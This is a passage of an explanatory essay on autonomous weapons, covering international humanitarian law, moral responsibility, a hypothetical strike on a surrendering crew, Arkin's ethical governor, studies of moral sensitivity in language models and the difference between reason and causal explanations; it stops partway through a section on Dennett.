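# Moral understanding, explainability and responsibility for autonomous weapons

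## Background: autonomous weapons, responsibility and explanation

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. They can be as simple as a land mine or as complex as a drone with image-recognition software. In either case, a person activates the weapon, and something in its surroundings then triggers the strike.

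Much of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns moral understanding, which no weapon in service has. Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong, well enough to apply the reasons to new cases. For example, a soldier who sees an enemy drop his rifle and raise his hands can usually grasp that shooting him has just become wrong, and why. When a strike goes wrong, people still have to explain why the weapon attacked and decide who is responsible, and both tasks are harder when the weapon that picked the target did not understand what it was doing.

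### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, describes how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The ICRC adviser Neil Davison writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. The user therefore does not know which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

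A remotely piloted drone works differently, because a person watches the video feed, picks the target and orders the attack. This is true even if the drone flies itself to the area or homes in on a tank the pilot has marked. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target set in advance. It also excludes decision-support software, which sifts intelligence and recommends targets to an officer. The officer still makes the choice, even if they approve the recommendations too quickly or trust them too much.

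Military writers often sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of selecting and attacking targets. In the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), a human in the loop must act before anything fires, a human on the loop can always step in, and an out-of-the-loop weapon selects and attacks by itself. The last two categories are hard to separate. For example, a sentry gun shoots at anything that moves in its sector, but its commander can turn it off. The entry classes the gun as autonomous despite the off switch, along with the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, two defensive systems that react far faster than any supervisor could.

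Some reporters define autonomous weapons more narrowly than the ICRC does, which is why some headlines seem to contradict it. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reserves "fully autonomous" for a single weapon that navigates, detects, selects and strikes, and concluded after more than a dozen interviews that there was none. The ICRC's definition, the relevant one here, includes mines, so by that definition armies have used autonomous weapons for generations.

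According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons in use in 2026 attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and with an operator who can intervene. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts radar emitters, has been in service since the 1990s. In Ukraine the typical system is still semi-autonomous. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes drones on both sides that recognise targets and guide themselves in, and considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. Some systems may already be more autonomous than the typical one. In late 2025 a consultant to Ukraine's forces examined a captured Russian drone that, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, could find and attack targets on its own. In January 2026 a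 small drone on a Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it, while a pilot stood by and did not intervene (InternetUA, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль*, 2026). The drone operated inside a map that people had drawn (Amir, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, 2026). No treaty deals specifically with such weapons as a class, and a UN conference in November 2026 did not produce a mandate to negotiate one (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

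### The rules an attack must satisfy

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and it applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Four of its rules come up often in discussions of autonomous weapons.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. For example, they may attack a truck taking soldiers to the front, but not the same model of truck carrying a family away from the fighting.

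Nobody may attack a fighter who is *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight"), meaning one who has surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become defenceless through wounds or sickness. A rifleman who fired a minute ago but now lies unconscious has this protection. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, protects anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should in the circumstances recognise, as out of the fight.

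Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, destroying one parked fuel truck does not justify bringing down the occupied apartment block beside it.

Precautions are the feasible steps attackers must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing the less harmful weapon, giving warning, and calling off the attack if the facts change. For example, a pilot who sees a school bus pull up beside the target must call off the attack if she still can.

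Surrender can be hard to recognise. The law prescribes no single way of doing it. Some states, including Belgium and France, read a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, read it as a wish to negotiate or communicate. The ICRC adds that a sensor may detect similar movements when a soldier lays down a weapon and when one prepares to shoulder it. A person's status can also change within seconds.

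Someone using an ordinary weapon can apply these rules to a particular target shortly before firing. With an autonomous weapon, human judgement is certain only up to activation, before anyone knows what the target will be. The ICRC concludes that commanders must be satisfied beforehand that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active, allowing for any change they could reasonably foresee. States disagree about when an "attack" begins, so not all of them will accept this reading, but it is hard to see what else could replace a judgement that no human will be there to make. The ICRC thinks commanders can make this assessment only under strict limits on targets, area and duration. It also compares using a weapon to firing blind if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output.

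### Responsibility and its conditions

Philosophers traditionally hold that moral responsibility requires control and knowledge. A person has control when they can weigh the options and decide, and their decision brings about the result. They meet the knowledge condition when they know, or ought to know, what they are doing and what may come of it, so ignorance is not always an excuse. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of a driver who has never heard of the rule against running red lights and causes an accident by running one. The driver is still responsible, because drivers have a duty to know the rule.

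The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow hold that a person is responsible for events only if they can still influence them once they are under way. Nobody can do that with a machine that acts on its own after release, so they conclude that there is a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm that calls for blame but there is nobody it would be fair to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann reject the requirement. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure may come, drives anyway, has one at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver controls nothing at the moment of the crash, but few people would say that this alone removes responsibility, since the driver took a known risk on purpose.

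The example is partly persuasive, but it makes responsibility depend mostly on knowledge. The driver is responsible because anyone in that position could foresee that kind of accident. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that the comparison does not help when a machine does a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen.

"Responsible" also has several meanings, and people arguing about weapons often slip from one to another. Lauwaert and Oimann's stock example is a scientist who handles a glass tube of poison, and a slightly extended version can illustrate the four meanings that matter most here.

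She has a duty to check the tube for cracks. This forward-looking duty comes with her role and exists whether or not there is ever an accident. If the tube breaks and colleagues die, she is answerable, which means that others may fairly demand her reasons for handling it as she did. She may have a good reply. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she caused the deaths but does not deserve blame, as she would if she had dropped the tube in order to kill. Legal liability depends on what the law provides and may not match these other kinds of responsibility. A court might order the laboratory to pay compensation even though nobody there did anything blameworthy.

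In war, too, a commander can be answerable for a strike without being to blame for it, and a state can owe reparation even if no individual has committed a crime. Someone may therefore still owe an explanation when an inquiry finds nobody to blame.

### Opacity and two kinds of explanation

Opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Software built by machine learning, which produces a model by training on examples, is often highly opaque. Davison describes many such models as black boxes that are extremely difficult for humans to predict, understand, explain and test.

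A causal explanation gives the inputs and internal steps that produced an output, such as an image, a score and a threshold. A reason explanation gives what an agent thought counted in favour of its act. For example, a gunner might say she fired because the tank was turning its gun on her platoon.

### The example strike

In a hypothetical strike, a commander releases a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and dives on an object that matches its target profile. The profile here covers armoured vehicles, and the commander limits the drone to an area of 24 square kilometres and a period of 40 minutes. After release, nobody chooses or approves the target.

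During that time the munition's sensors pick up an armoured vehicle. The software scores the match at 0.94, above the firing threshold of 0.85, so the munition dives. It kills the four crew members, who were showing a white flag to signal surrender.

In tests the weapon had identified vehicle types correctly 97% of the time. It had no means of detecting surrender.

| Fact | Value in the example strike |
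|---|---|
| Intended targets | Armoured vehicles |
| Area and period of operation | 24 square kilometres, 40 minutes |
| Score for the vehicle | 0.94 |
| Firing threshold | 0.85 |
| Correct identification of vehicle types in tests | 97% |
| Means of detecting surrender | None |
| Deaths | Four crew, showing a white flag |

The technology is plausible. Euromaidan Press describes a scenario in which a drone's software reports a high-probability match, "enough to trip the engagement threshold", and the drone dives. A German developer showed the outlet images of Russian combat vehicles with a percentage above each, which reached 90% for some of the nearer vehicles.

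The 97% is a success rate over many test vehicles, so about three in a hundred results were wrong. The 0.94 is the score for one vehicle on one occasion, and it does not necessarily mean a 94% chance of being right. The 0.85 is a threshold that somebody chose. None of these numbers measures what the crew was doing. A threshold of 0.95 would have spared these four people, but only by luck, because the same vehicle might also have scored 0.94 with its crew still fighting, and a vehicle with a surrendering crew might have scored 0.99 in a clearer view.

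The weapon did not malfunction either. It was searching for armoured vehicles and found one. The ICRC classes such vehicles as military objectives "by nature" and considers autonomous weapons least likely to go wrong against targets of this kind, because a tank does not suddenly become a civilian object. But the people inside can stop being lawful targets within seconds, by holding up a white cloth to surrender.

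One could say that the weapon missed a flag, which seems like a fault that a better camera and more training data might fix. One could also say that it did not understand what a flag is for, or why anyone should hold fire on seeing one, and it is much less clear how to fix that.

Engineers with good records might recover the image, the score and the threshold, which would give a causal explanation, perhaps a complete one. Relatives of the crew who asked why the four had to die would be asking for something else, and it is not obvious that the weapon's records could contain it.

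Who is responsible for what happened? The commander chose the area and the time. The makers (the people and companies that design, train, test and supply the weapon) delivered one that could not detect surrender. A state bought it and used it in war. The facts above don't establish whether anyone told the commander that the weapon could not detect surrender, or whether the commander should have known without being told.

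## Can the weapon recognise what matters morally?

The munition in the example strike could recognise an armoured vehicle but not a surrender. Whether engineers could build one that recognises surrenders depends on what such recognition involves, so this section begins with what philosophers mean by moral understanding.

### What moral understanding requires

According to the philosopher Alison Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong has six abilities. They can follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong, and they can explain it in their own words. They can conclude that the act is wrong when given the reasons, and supply the reasons when told that it is wrong. They can also do both in a similar case where the details differ.

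Recognising similar cases is the hard part. Suppose a sergeant tells a recruit not to shoot at people with a white flag, because they are out of the fight. Later the recruit sees an unarmed driver, badly hurt, crawling away from a burning vehicle, and he shoots her because she has no flag. He could repeat the sergeant's reason word for word, but he did not understand it well enough to see that it covered her too.

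*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and criticises Hills's list of abilities as too narrow, partly because it leaves out first-person experience. A soldier who has once had to surrender may understand surrender better than one who has only read about it, even if they would explain it in the same words. The dispute hardly matters for a target classifier, which has neither the abilities nor the experience. It matters more for language models, which can produce explanations but have no experience of surrendering.

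Being able to explain why something is wrong may not be enough for moral understanding either. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise the price beyond what many patients can pay. The manager can explain why this would be wrong, but does not treat that as a reason against doing it. Dishaw thinks the manager lacks a basic part of moral understanding, which is grasping how a fact bears on what to do. In a variant of the story, the manager concludes that raising the price would be unacceptable, then does it anyway for the money. This second manager understands well enough and fails only in motivation.

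One can test a weapon at three levels with these cases in mind. It detects a morally relevant fact if its sensors and software register, for example, that a crew is surrendering. It weighs the fact if the surrender counts against attacking, and counts for enough. It acts because of the fact if the surrender is what makes it hold fire. A munition whose battery dies on the way to the target also spares the crew, but the surrender had nothing to do with it. (Strictly, acting because of a fact goes a little beyond understanding it, as the weak-willed manager shows, but anyone judging a weapon needs to know about both.)

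The munition in the example strike fails at detecting, so it never had a surrender to weigh.

### Why accuracy on vehicles reveals nothing about surrender

Suppose the munition recognises 97% of armoured vehicles, as it did in tests, whatever their crews are doing. If it meets 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which have surrendering crews, it attacks 970, including about 19 of those 20. Better vehicle recognition would make this slightly worse, because at 99% the munition would attack practically all 20.

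Now suppose the makers add a surrender detector. It correctly identifies 80% of surrendering crews and wrongly classifies 5% of crews that are still fighting as surrendering. These rates are invented, but any real detector would make both kinds of mistake.

| | Fighting crews | Surrendering crews |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles met | 980 | 20 |
| Attacked without a surrender detector | 951 | 19 |
| Attacked with the detector | 903 | 4 |

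The detector saves about 15 crews and lets 48 fighting vehicles go, or roughly three for each crew it spares. The makers could make it more sensitive, which would save more crews but let more fighting vehicles escape. More test data cannot settle how many escapes an army should accept to spare one crew, because that depends on how much a surrender should count. Somebody has to decide this before release by choosing a setting, which the weapon then applies to every crew it meets. Enemy soldiers who learned how the detector worked might also hang white sheets from all their vehicles, and the setting would then be wrong because the detector would let too many fighting vehicles go.

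So a detector would help with detecting, and people would still be doing the weighing.

### Can moral judgement be written down?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons in 2015. They wanted objections that would hold however good the technology became. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out one of them, the codifiability argument, in steps:

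1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues mainly argue that nobody can codify moral judgement. They cite John McDowell, who thought that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, would seem wrong in some cases. They also cite Jonathan Dancy, who denies that good moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Some philosophers who do believe in principles accept that applying them takes judgement. For example, "do not attack anyone who has surrendered" is a sound principle, but it does not settle whether a crew that has stopped its vehicle and switched off the engine has surrendered.

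The claim that a machine needs a complete list of principles is easier to dispute. As noted in the blog post, a machine-learning system can infer principles from many sample cases, so nobody has to write them down. Vehicle recognition already works this way. It would be very hard to write complete rules for telling a tank from a truck in an infrared image, yet a trained classifier can be right most of the time. Perhaps engineers could train a system on human judgements about surrender in the same way.

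Purves and colleagues concede that they could be mistaken, but reply that their argument, if correct, applies to every future machine. That may be true, but a state deciding whether to buy a weapon still needs to know whether the argument is correct.

Part of the codifiability argument still holds, though. If nobody can list everything that bears on whether an attack is right, nobody can put together a complete set of training examples or test cases. A tester can try white flags, raised hands and abandoned rifles and still not think of a crew that surrenders by radio. The argument is therefore a rather weak proof about what machines can do, but a much better warning about how much a test can establish.

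Anyone who tries to write the principles down has to choose among ethical theories. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, points out that Kant's absolute prohibitions, a utilitarian balance of harms and benefits, and the just war tradition (a long-standing body of thought on when and how people may fight) produce very different criteria for using violence. A weapon that could reflect on its instructions and pick its own criteria would relieve the programmers of the choice, but it might also disagree with its commander, and Bellaby thinks it would be too unpredictable to be useful to an army.

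### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin set out to codify something narrower than morality. With two colleagues at Georgia Tech, he built a prototype "ethical governor", which they named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor enforces the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fire. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it works through these steps:

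1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into short statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". One statement records whether the software has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. It retrieves the rules in force. A permanent store holds the laws of war, and a temporary store holds the rules of engagement for the mission.
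4. It compares the statements with the prohibitions. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
6. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. A table gives the harm it may accept at each of five levels of military importance. If every option does too much harm, it blocks the attack.
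7. If the attack has passed every check, the governor lets it through. If not, it reports which rule stood in the way, so that the software or a human commander can plan again.

Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the area where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another scenario an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, although the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

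In the cemetery case, the governor only checked a position on a map, although the result looks like moral judgement. The same rule would not have protected the soldiers if they had held the funeral in an open field, and it would have blocked an attack on a mortar crew firing from among the graves. The weighing in the taxi case came from a table that people had filled in beforehand with values they made up for the demonstration.

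In Arkin's design, if a target the weapon has already identified surrenders or is wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. This step would not have saved the crew in the example strike. The governor would have had statements that the target was an armoured vehicle, that the score was above the threshold and that the vehicle was inside the permitted area. Nothing on board could have produced a statement about surrender, so the prohibition on attacking people who have surrendered would not have applied. Assuming that the orders called for attacking armoured vehicles and no civilians were close by, the governor would have let the munition dive.

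A stricter governor could require positive evidence that the crew was still fighting, instead of allowing an attack whenever there was no evidence of surrender. This would protect more people, but a munition that detects little more than a vehicle's outline and heat might then hardly ever fire.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin names several "daunting problems" that remain, including perception good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants and a way to turn treaties and battlefield ethics into something a machine can reason with. The governor is a way of obeying rules once the relevant facts are known, but in the example strike the relevant fact was missing.

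### The comparison with soldiers

Arkin claims that machines could behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, and that this is reason enough to pursue them. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when the target is uncertain. It does not get angry or frightened. It may have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from more sources before firing. It could report crimes by the soldiers around it. It could also avoid the human habit of forcing new evidence into an expected pattern, which Arkin regards as one likely cause of the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

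Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking them or damaging property when it was not necessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and just 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* treats some of Arkin's architecture as dated but defends his standard that autonomous weapons should perform better than the average human soldier.

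These numbers are disturbing, but they measure attitudes and mistreatment, not how often soldiers shoot people who are surrendering. There is also no comparable figure for machines.

*Should we stop killer robots?* uses invented figures to compare a soldier who has sound moral judgement with a machine that has none. The soldier is slow and makes mistakes about the facts, and so picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. The machine does so 5% of the time. If those are the only two options, it is hard to insist on using the soldier.

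However, a weapon can have a low overall error rate and still get nearly every case of one kind wrong. About 19 of the munition's 970 attacks, or 2%, hit surrendering crews. If those are its only mistakes, it has a lower error rate than both the soldier and the machine in the blog post. Yet it attacks 97% of the crews that surrender to it, and the rest survive only because it fails to recognise their vehicles. A soldier with a worse overall record might spare nearly everyone who surrendered. Every copy of the munition also has the same flaw, whereas one soldier's anger or carelessness need not affect other soldiers.

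Arkin's standard is still sensible if the comparison covers surrendering fighters, wounded fighters and civilians separately. It will be easiest to meet where few such people are present. *Robots and respect* argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in specific, restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged. Defence against incoming missiles is perhaps the clearest example, because the weapon does not have to recognise surrender.

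### Would correct behaviour be enough?

The other argument from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser applies even to a machine that never attacks the wrong target. They imagine a racist soldier who wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity but shoots only lawful targets. Most people would object to sending him to fight even though he chooses his targets correctly, because his reason for killing could not justify it. They also describe a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules without grasping the moral reasons behind them. They think an autonomous weapon is similar, because it has no attitudes towards reasons and so cannot act for the right ones.

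They conclude that there is a strong reason against using autonomous weapons to make life-and-death decisions, but accept that other reasons, such as far fewer wrongful deaths, could outweigh it. They also grant that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be morally better than an ordinary one.

One reply is that real soldiers do not necessarily act in an ideal way either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues on that basis that deploying autonomous weapons can be morally preferable. This has some force, because if the alternative to the munition is the racist soldier, the demand for right reasons does not favour the soldier.

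Another reply is that weapons should not be compared with soldiers. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, maintain that machines only execute processes and do not decide, choose or act. We expect the gunner, not the artillery shell, to have good reasons. If that is right, the objection should be about people. In the example strike, the commander had a reason to attack armoured vehicles in that area, but it did not extend to the four crew members who had surrendered, so nobody had a reason to kill them.

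Acting for the right reason also makes a practical difference. Suppose a gunner spares crews that have stopped fighting, while a munition spares any vehicle showing a patch of white cloth. Both spare a crew that surrenders with a white flag, so a tester who showed them only flags would think they were equally good. But if a crew has no cloth and climbs out with its hands up, the gunner holds fire and the munition attacks. The munition also spares a crew that is still fighting if it has left a white towel to dry on the turret.

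So some of the worry about right reasons is a worry about unfamiliar cases, which testers can investigate. The rest is an intuition that killing a person requires a reason in the mind of whoever does it. Purves and colleagues have good examples to support this intuition, but they are unlikely to persuade someone who cares only about who lives and who dies.

### Leaving the judgement to people

Wood and Rebera also think that rules cannot capture good judgement. Their examples include the "naked soldier" cases, in which someone sees a lawful target bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Many people would hesitate to shoot, but a targeting system could correctly classify the man as a combatant and miss everything that makes them hesitate. Wood and Rebera do not take a side on whether shooting him is permissible. They argue that nobody could train a system on every factor that might matter, while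 a person can hesitate because of something they were not looking for.

They argue only briefly that machines cannot have this ability. They write that if anyone could codify it, engineers could build it into the system and likely would. This has the same weakness as the codifiability argument, because engineers can train a system on examples without codifying anything. Their point that a system cannot be trained on every factor is better, although no human has experienced every factor either.

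The paper is more useful on commanders. Wood and Rebera want them to apply their own judgement to the weapon and learn its limits through familiarity, much as a handler gets to know an animal. They think a commander should not normally deploy an opaque system. But they treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. They would therefore allow an opaque system when the commander has no better option and would otherwise run out of judgement for later decisions. Even then, a commander with only a modest grasp of how the system works should set conservative limits on where and when it operates, and one without even a minimal understanding should not use it.

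This is sound advice, but it relies heavily on commanders having good judgement. In the survey Arkin cites, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to, although they said they had received ethics training. Wood and Rebera would answer that superiors should take such decisions away from people who cannot make them well, but this requires superiors to judge their subordinates well.

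The timing is a bigger problem. Even a wise commander who fully understood that the munition cannot recognise surrender could not know, when releasing it, that a particular crew would raise a white flag half an hour later. The commander could keep the munition away from places where surrenders are likely, such as a collapsing front line. That would make a wrongful attack less likely but would not help a crew that surrendered somewhere unexpected.

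### Do language models change the picture?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a huge amount of text and produces text in reply. Given a written description of a crew with a white flag, a good model can conclude that attacking would be wrong and explain why. It can usually do the same for the wounded driver with no flag. It appears to have most or all of Hills's six abilities, while a target classifier has none.

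Researchers have begun to measure how well AI models recognise what matters morally. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave six models twelve short moral scenarios from published research. They also collected answers from 22 non-philosophers and kept the best one for each scenario. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs on five points: identifying the morally relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a clear conclusion, and noticing what further information would help.

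No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five. Four of the six models did better than the humans at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o was the strongest at this, winning an estimated 58% or so of comparisons with the human answers, a real but modest lead. Only GPT-4o did better than the humans at giving reasons.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant features with irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than humans at finding the relevant features. This result matters more for weapons than the first, because a weapon on a battlefield would also have to pick out the morally relevant features from everything else. The first experiment's scenarios had also been published, so they may have been in the models' training data, which could have inflated the models' scores.

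A later study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), found more encouraging results. The researchers tested eight newer models on 1,000 computer-generated scenarios. They presented each scenario in a clean version and in versions with irrelevant material added, such as an emotional story before it, extra details, or an unrelated chat history. A program compared the meaning of the features a model listed for the clean and noisy versions. The noise often changed how many features the models listed, but what they listed stayed much the same for all eight models and every kind of noise.

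The two studies measured different things, so they don't establish that the newer models have overcome the weakness that appeared in 2025, though they may have. In 2025 people judged the models' answers against human answers. In 2026 the program compared each model's answers only with that model's other answers, so a model that overlooked the same important feature in both versions would have scored well. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that models pick out the right features in clean cases.

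The munition's score for a vehicle might hardly change when someone adds irrelevant clutter to the scene, but a white flag would hardly change it either. To catch that fault, a tester should compare pairs of scenes that differ in one morally relevant fact and check that the output changes.

Good answers also leave open whether the model understands anything. Kilov and colleagues (2025) draw an analogy with a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. It would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would credit it with understanding mathematics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that successful answers in moral scenarios do not show the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind a moral judgement. It adds that a model can answer from several incompatible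 moral standpoints, whereas we would expect a person to have a fairly stable one.

A wrong verdict does not prove a lack of understanding. Dishaw describes a journalist, Anna, who is about to leave for a conflict zone and wonders whether to tell her family. She sees that keeping quiet would involve lying and that the truth would cause them sleepless nights. She gives weight to both, but reaches a conclusion that Dishaw stipulates is wrong. Anna still understands her situation better than someone who gets the right answer by tossing a coin. A study that only counts correct verdicts would rank the coin-tosser above Anna, which is a good reason to ask about features and reasons, as Kilov and colleagues did.

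A weapon designer would face further problems that neither study addresses. The models were given text in which somebody had already described the situation. A munition would first have to identify from an infrared image that the crew is surrendering. A language model given only the words "armoured vehicle, 0.94" has no more chance of sparing the crew than the governor had. The model's conclusion would also have to control the weapon, and earlier research that Kilov and colleagues cite suggests that models can discuss moral concepts well but still apply them inconsistently when making decisions.

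### Which conclusions hold for which machines

| | Target classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Only the kinds of thing its makers trained it to detect | Good on clear written scenarios, with mixed evidence when the relevant facts are buried |
| Weighing | None of its own, since people set the thresholds in advance | Can rank considerations and give reasons, but perhaps not from one stable standpoint |
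| Acting because of the fact | No grasp of the fact as a reason | Unsettled, and good answers alone cannot settle it |

A target classifier like the one in the example strike has no moral understanding, and identifying vehicle types more accurately will not give it any. Its makers can usefully add a detector for surrender, and perhaps another for wounds, but each would cover only the signs that somebody thought to include.

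It would be rash to claim that a language model either has or lacks moral understanding. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that some models can identify and explain morally relevant features in written scenarios about as well as ordinary people, and sometimes better. That would be a reason to test whether such a model can recognise surrender from real sensor data, in scenes its makers did not choose, but results from written scenarios would not replace that test.

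For any machine, success at one task is no evidence of success at another unless somebody has tested both, and no set of tests will include every situation in which an attack would be wrong. Even a long record of correct behaviour does not show that a machine acted because of the right facts. The stronger claim that no machine could ever have moral understanding remains unproven. An army does not need to settle that question to see that a munition unable to detect surrender should not operate where people are likely to surrender.

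## Explaining the actions of a machine without moral understanding

Suppose a soldier had killed the crew in the example strike. He was lying in a ditch with an anti-tank rocket when their vehicle came into view, and he fired even though they were showing a white flag. An investigator would ask him why. His answer would not change the damage, but it would heavily affect what people thought of him.

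### Sorting the answers to "why did you fire?"

| The soldier's answer | How he saw the surrender | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "They killed my friend, and I wanted them dead." | He recognised it and fired anyway | Malice |
| "I saw something white but didn't bother to look properly." | He knew they might be surrendering and took the risk | Recklessness |
| "I thought the flagpole was a rocket launcher." | He believed they were still fighting | Honest mistake |
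| "My lieutenant said to destroy it, flag or no flag." | He recognised it and did as he was told | Obedience |

A video of the shot might look the same in all four cases. Most people would blame the malicious soldier most, and the mistaken soldier little or not at all if a careful soldier could have made the same mistake. The obedient soldier shares the blame with his lieutenant because he understood what the order meant and could have refused.

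The soldier may be lying, so the investigator will compare his answer with the light, the distance and what he shouted to his comrades. The true answer also suggests what the army should do next. If he fired only because he didn't recognise the flag, better binoculars or more training might prevent a repeat. Neither would help if he recognised the flag and fired out of malice.

### How a reason differs from a cause

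*From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard distinction between two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on, whether or not it is true. The crew's surrender was a normative reason against firing. The mistaken soldier's motivating reason was that the crew had a rocket launcher, which was false. A reason explanation gives motivating reasons, so it can explain an act without justifying it.

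In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed an influential account of such explanations, in which a person's reason for acting consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the act would serve it. The mistaken soldier wanted to protect his platoon and believed that firing would do so. Davidson added that the desire and belief explain the act only if they caused it. If a soldier hated the crew and also believed they were about to shoot, he would have two reasons to fire, and whether he acted from malice or by mistake would depend on which reason caused him to fire.

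On this account, a reason explanation is a causal explanation in which the cause made the act seem worth doing to the person who did it. A muscle spasm can cause someone to pull a trigger, but it isn't their reason for firing, because it doesn't make firing seem worth doing.

Even a desire can cause an act without being the reason for it. A soldier might want to kill the crew and be so upset by the thought that his hand shakes and sets off the rocket. His desire caused the shot, but he did not fire in order to fulfil it. Davidson raised this problem himself, with the example of a nervous mountaineer, and doubted that anyone could fully specify how a desire must cause an act to count as the reason for it. So finding the internal state that caused an action, in a person or a machine, is not enough to find a reason for it.

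The word "because" has two uses that are easy to confuse. *Reasons and 'because'* (Freitag, 2024) argues that it can introduce a fact that explains something or express the speaker's own belief. "The rocket went off because the trigger moved" is false if the trigger did not move, but "I fired because they had a launcher" can still give a soldier's reason even if there was no launcher. Freitag concludes that reasons are mental states. If so, a machine can have reasons only if it has a mind.

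Reasons also affect which acts a person is responsible for. Baum and colleagues describe someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable coincidence, electrocutes a neighbour. Flipping the switch and electrocuting the neighbour are one action under two descriptions, and the person is directly responsible for it only under the first. Similarly, the mistaken soldier fired a rocket at a man who had a launcher and had surrendered, but he meant only to shoot at a man with a launcher.

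### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how we predict what things will do. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, summarise his answer as three "stances". From the physical stance, we use physics and chemistry to predict, for example, where a falling shell will land. From the design stance, we rely on what something is built to do, which is how most people can set an alarm clock for seven without knowing how it works inside. From the intentional stance, we treat something as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would sensibly do given them. Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who stays home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Those reasons explain her evening far better than a list of the states of her neurons would.

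The intentional stance also works for some machines. A chess player may do well to assume that the computer "wants" to protect its queen. For Dennett, something has beliefs in the ordinary sense if this approach predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail, and there is no further question about whether the beliefs are real.

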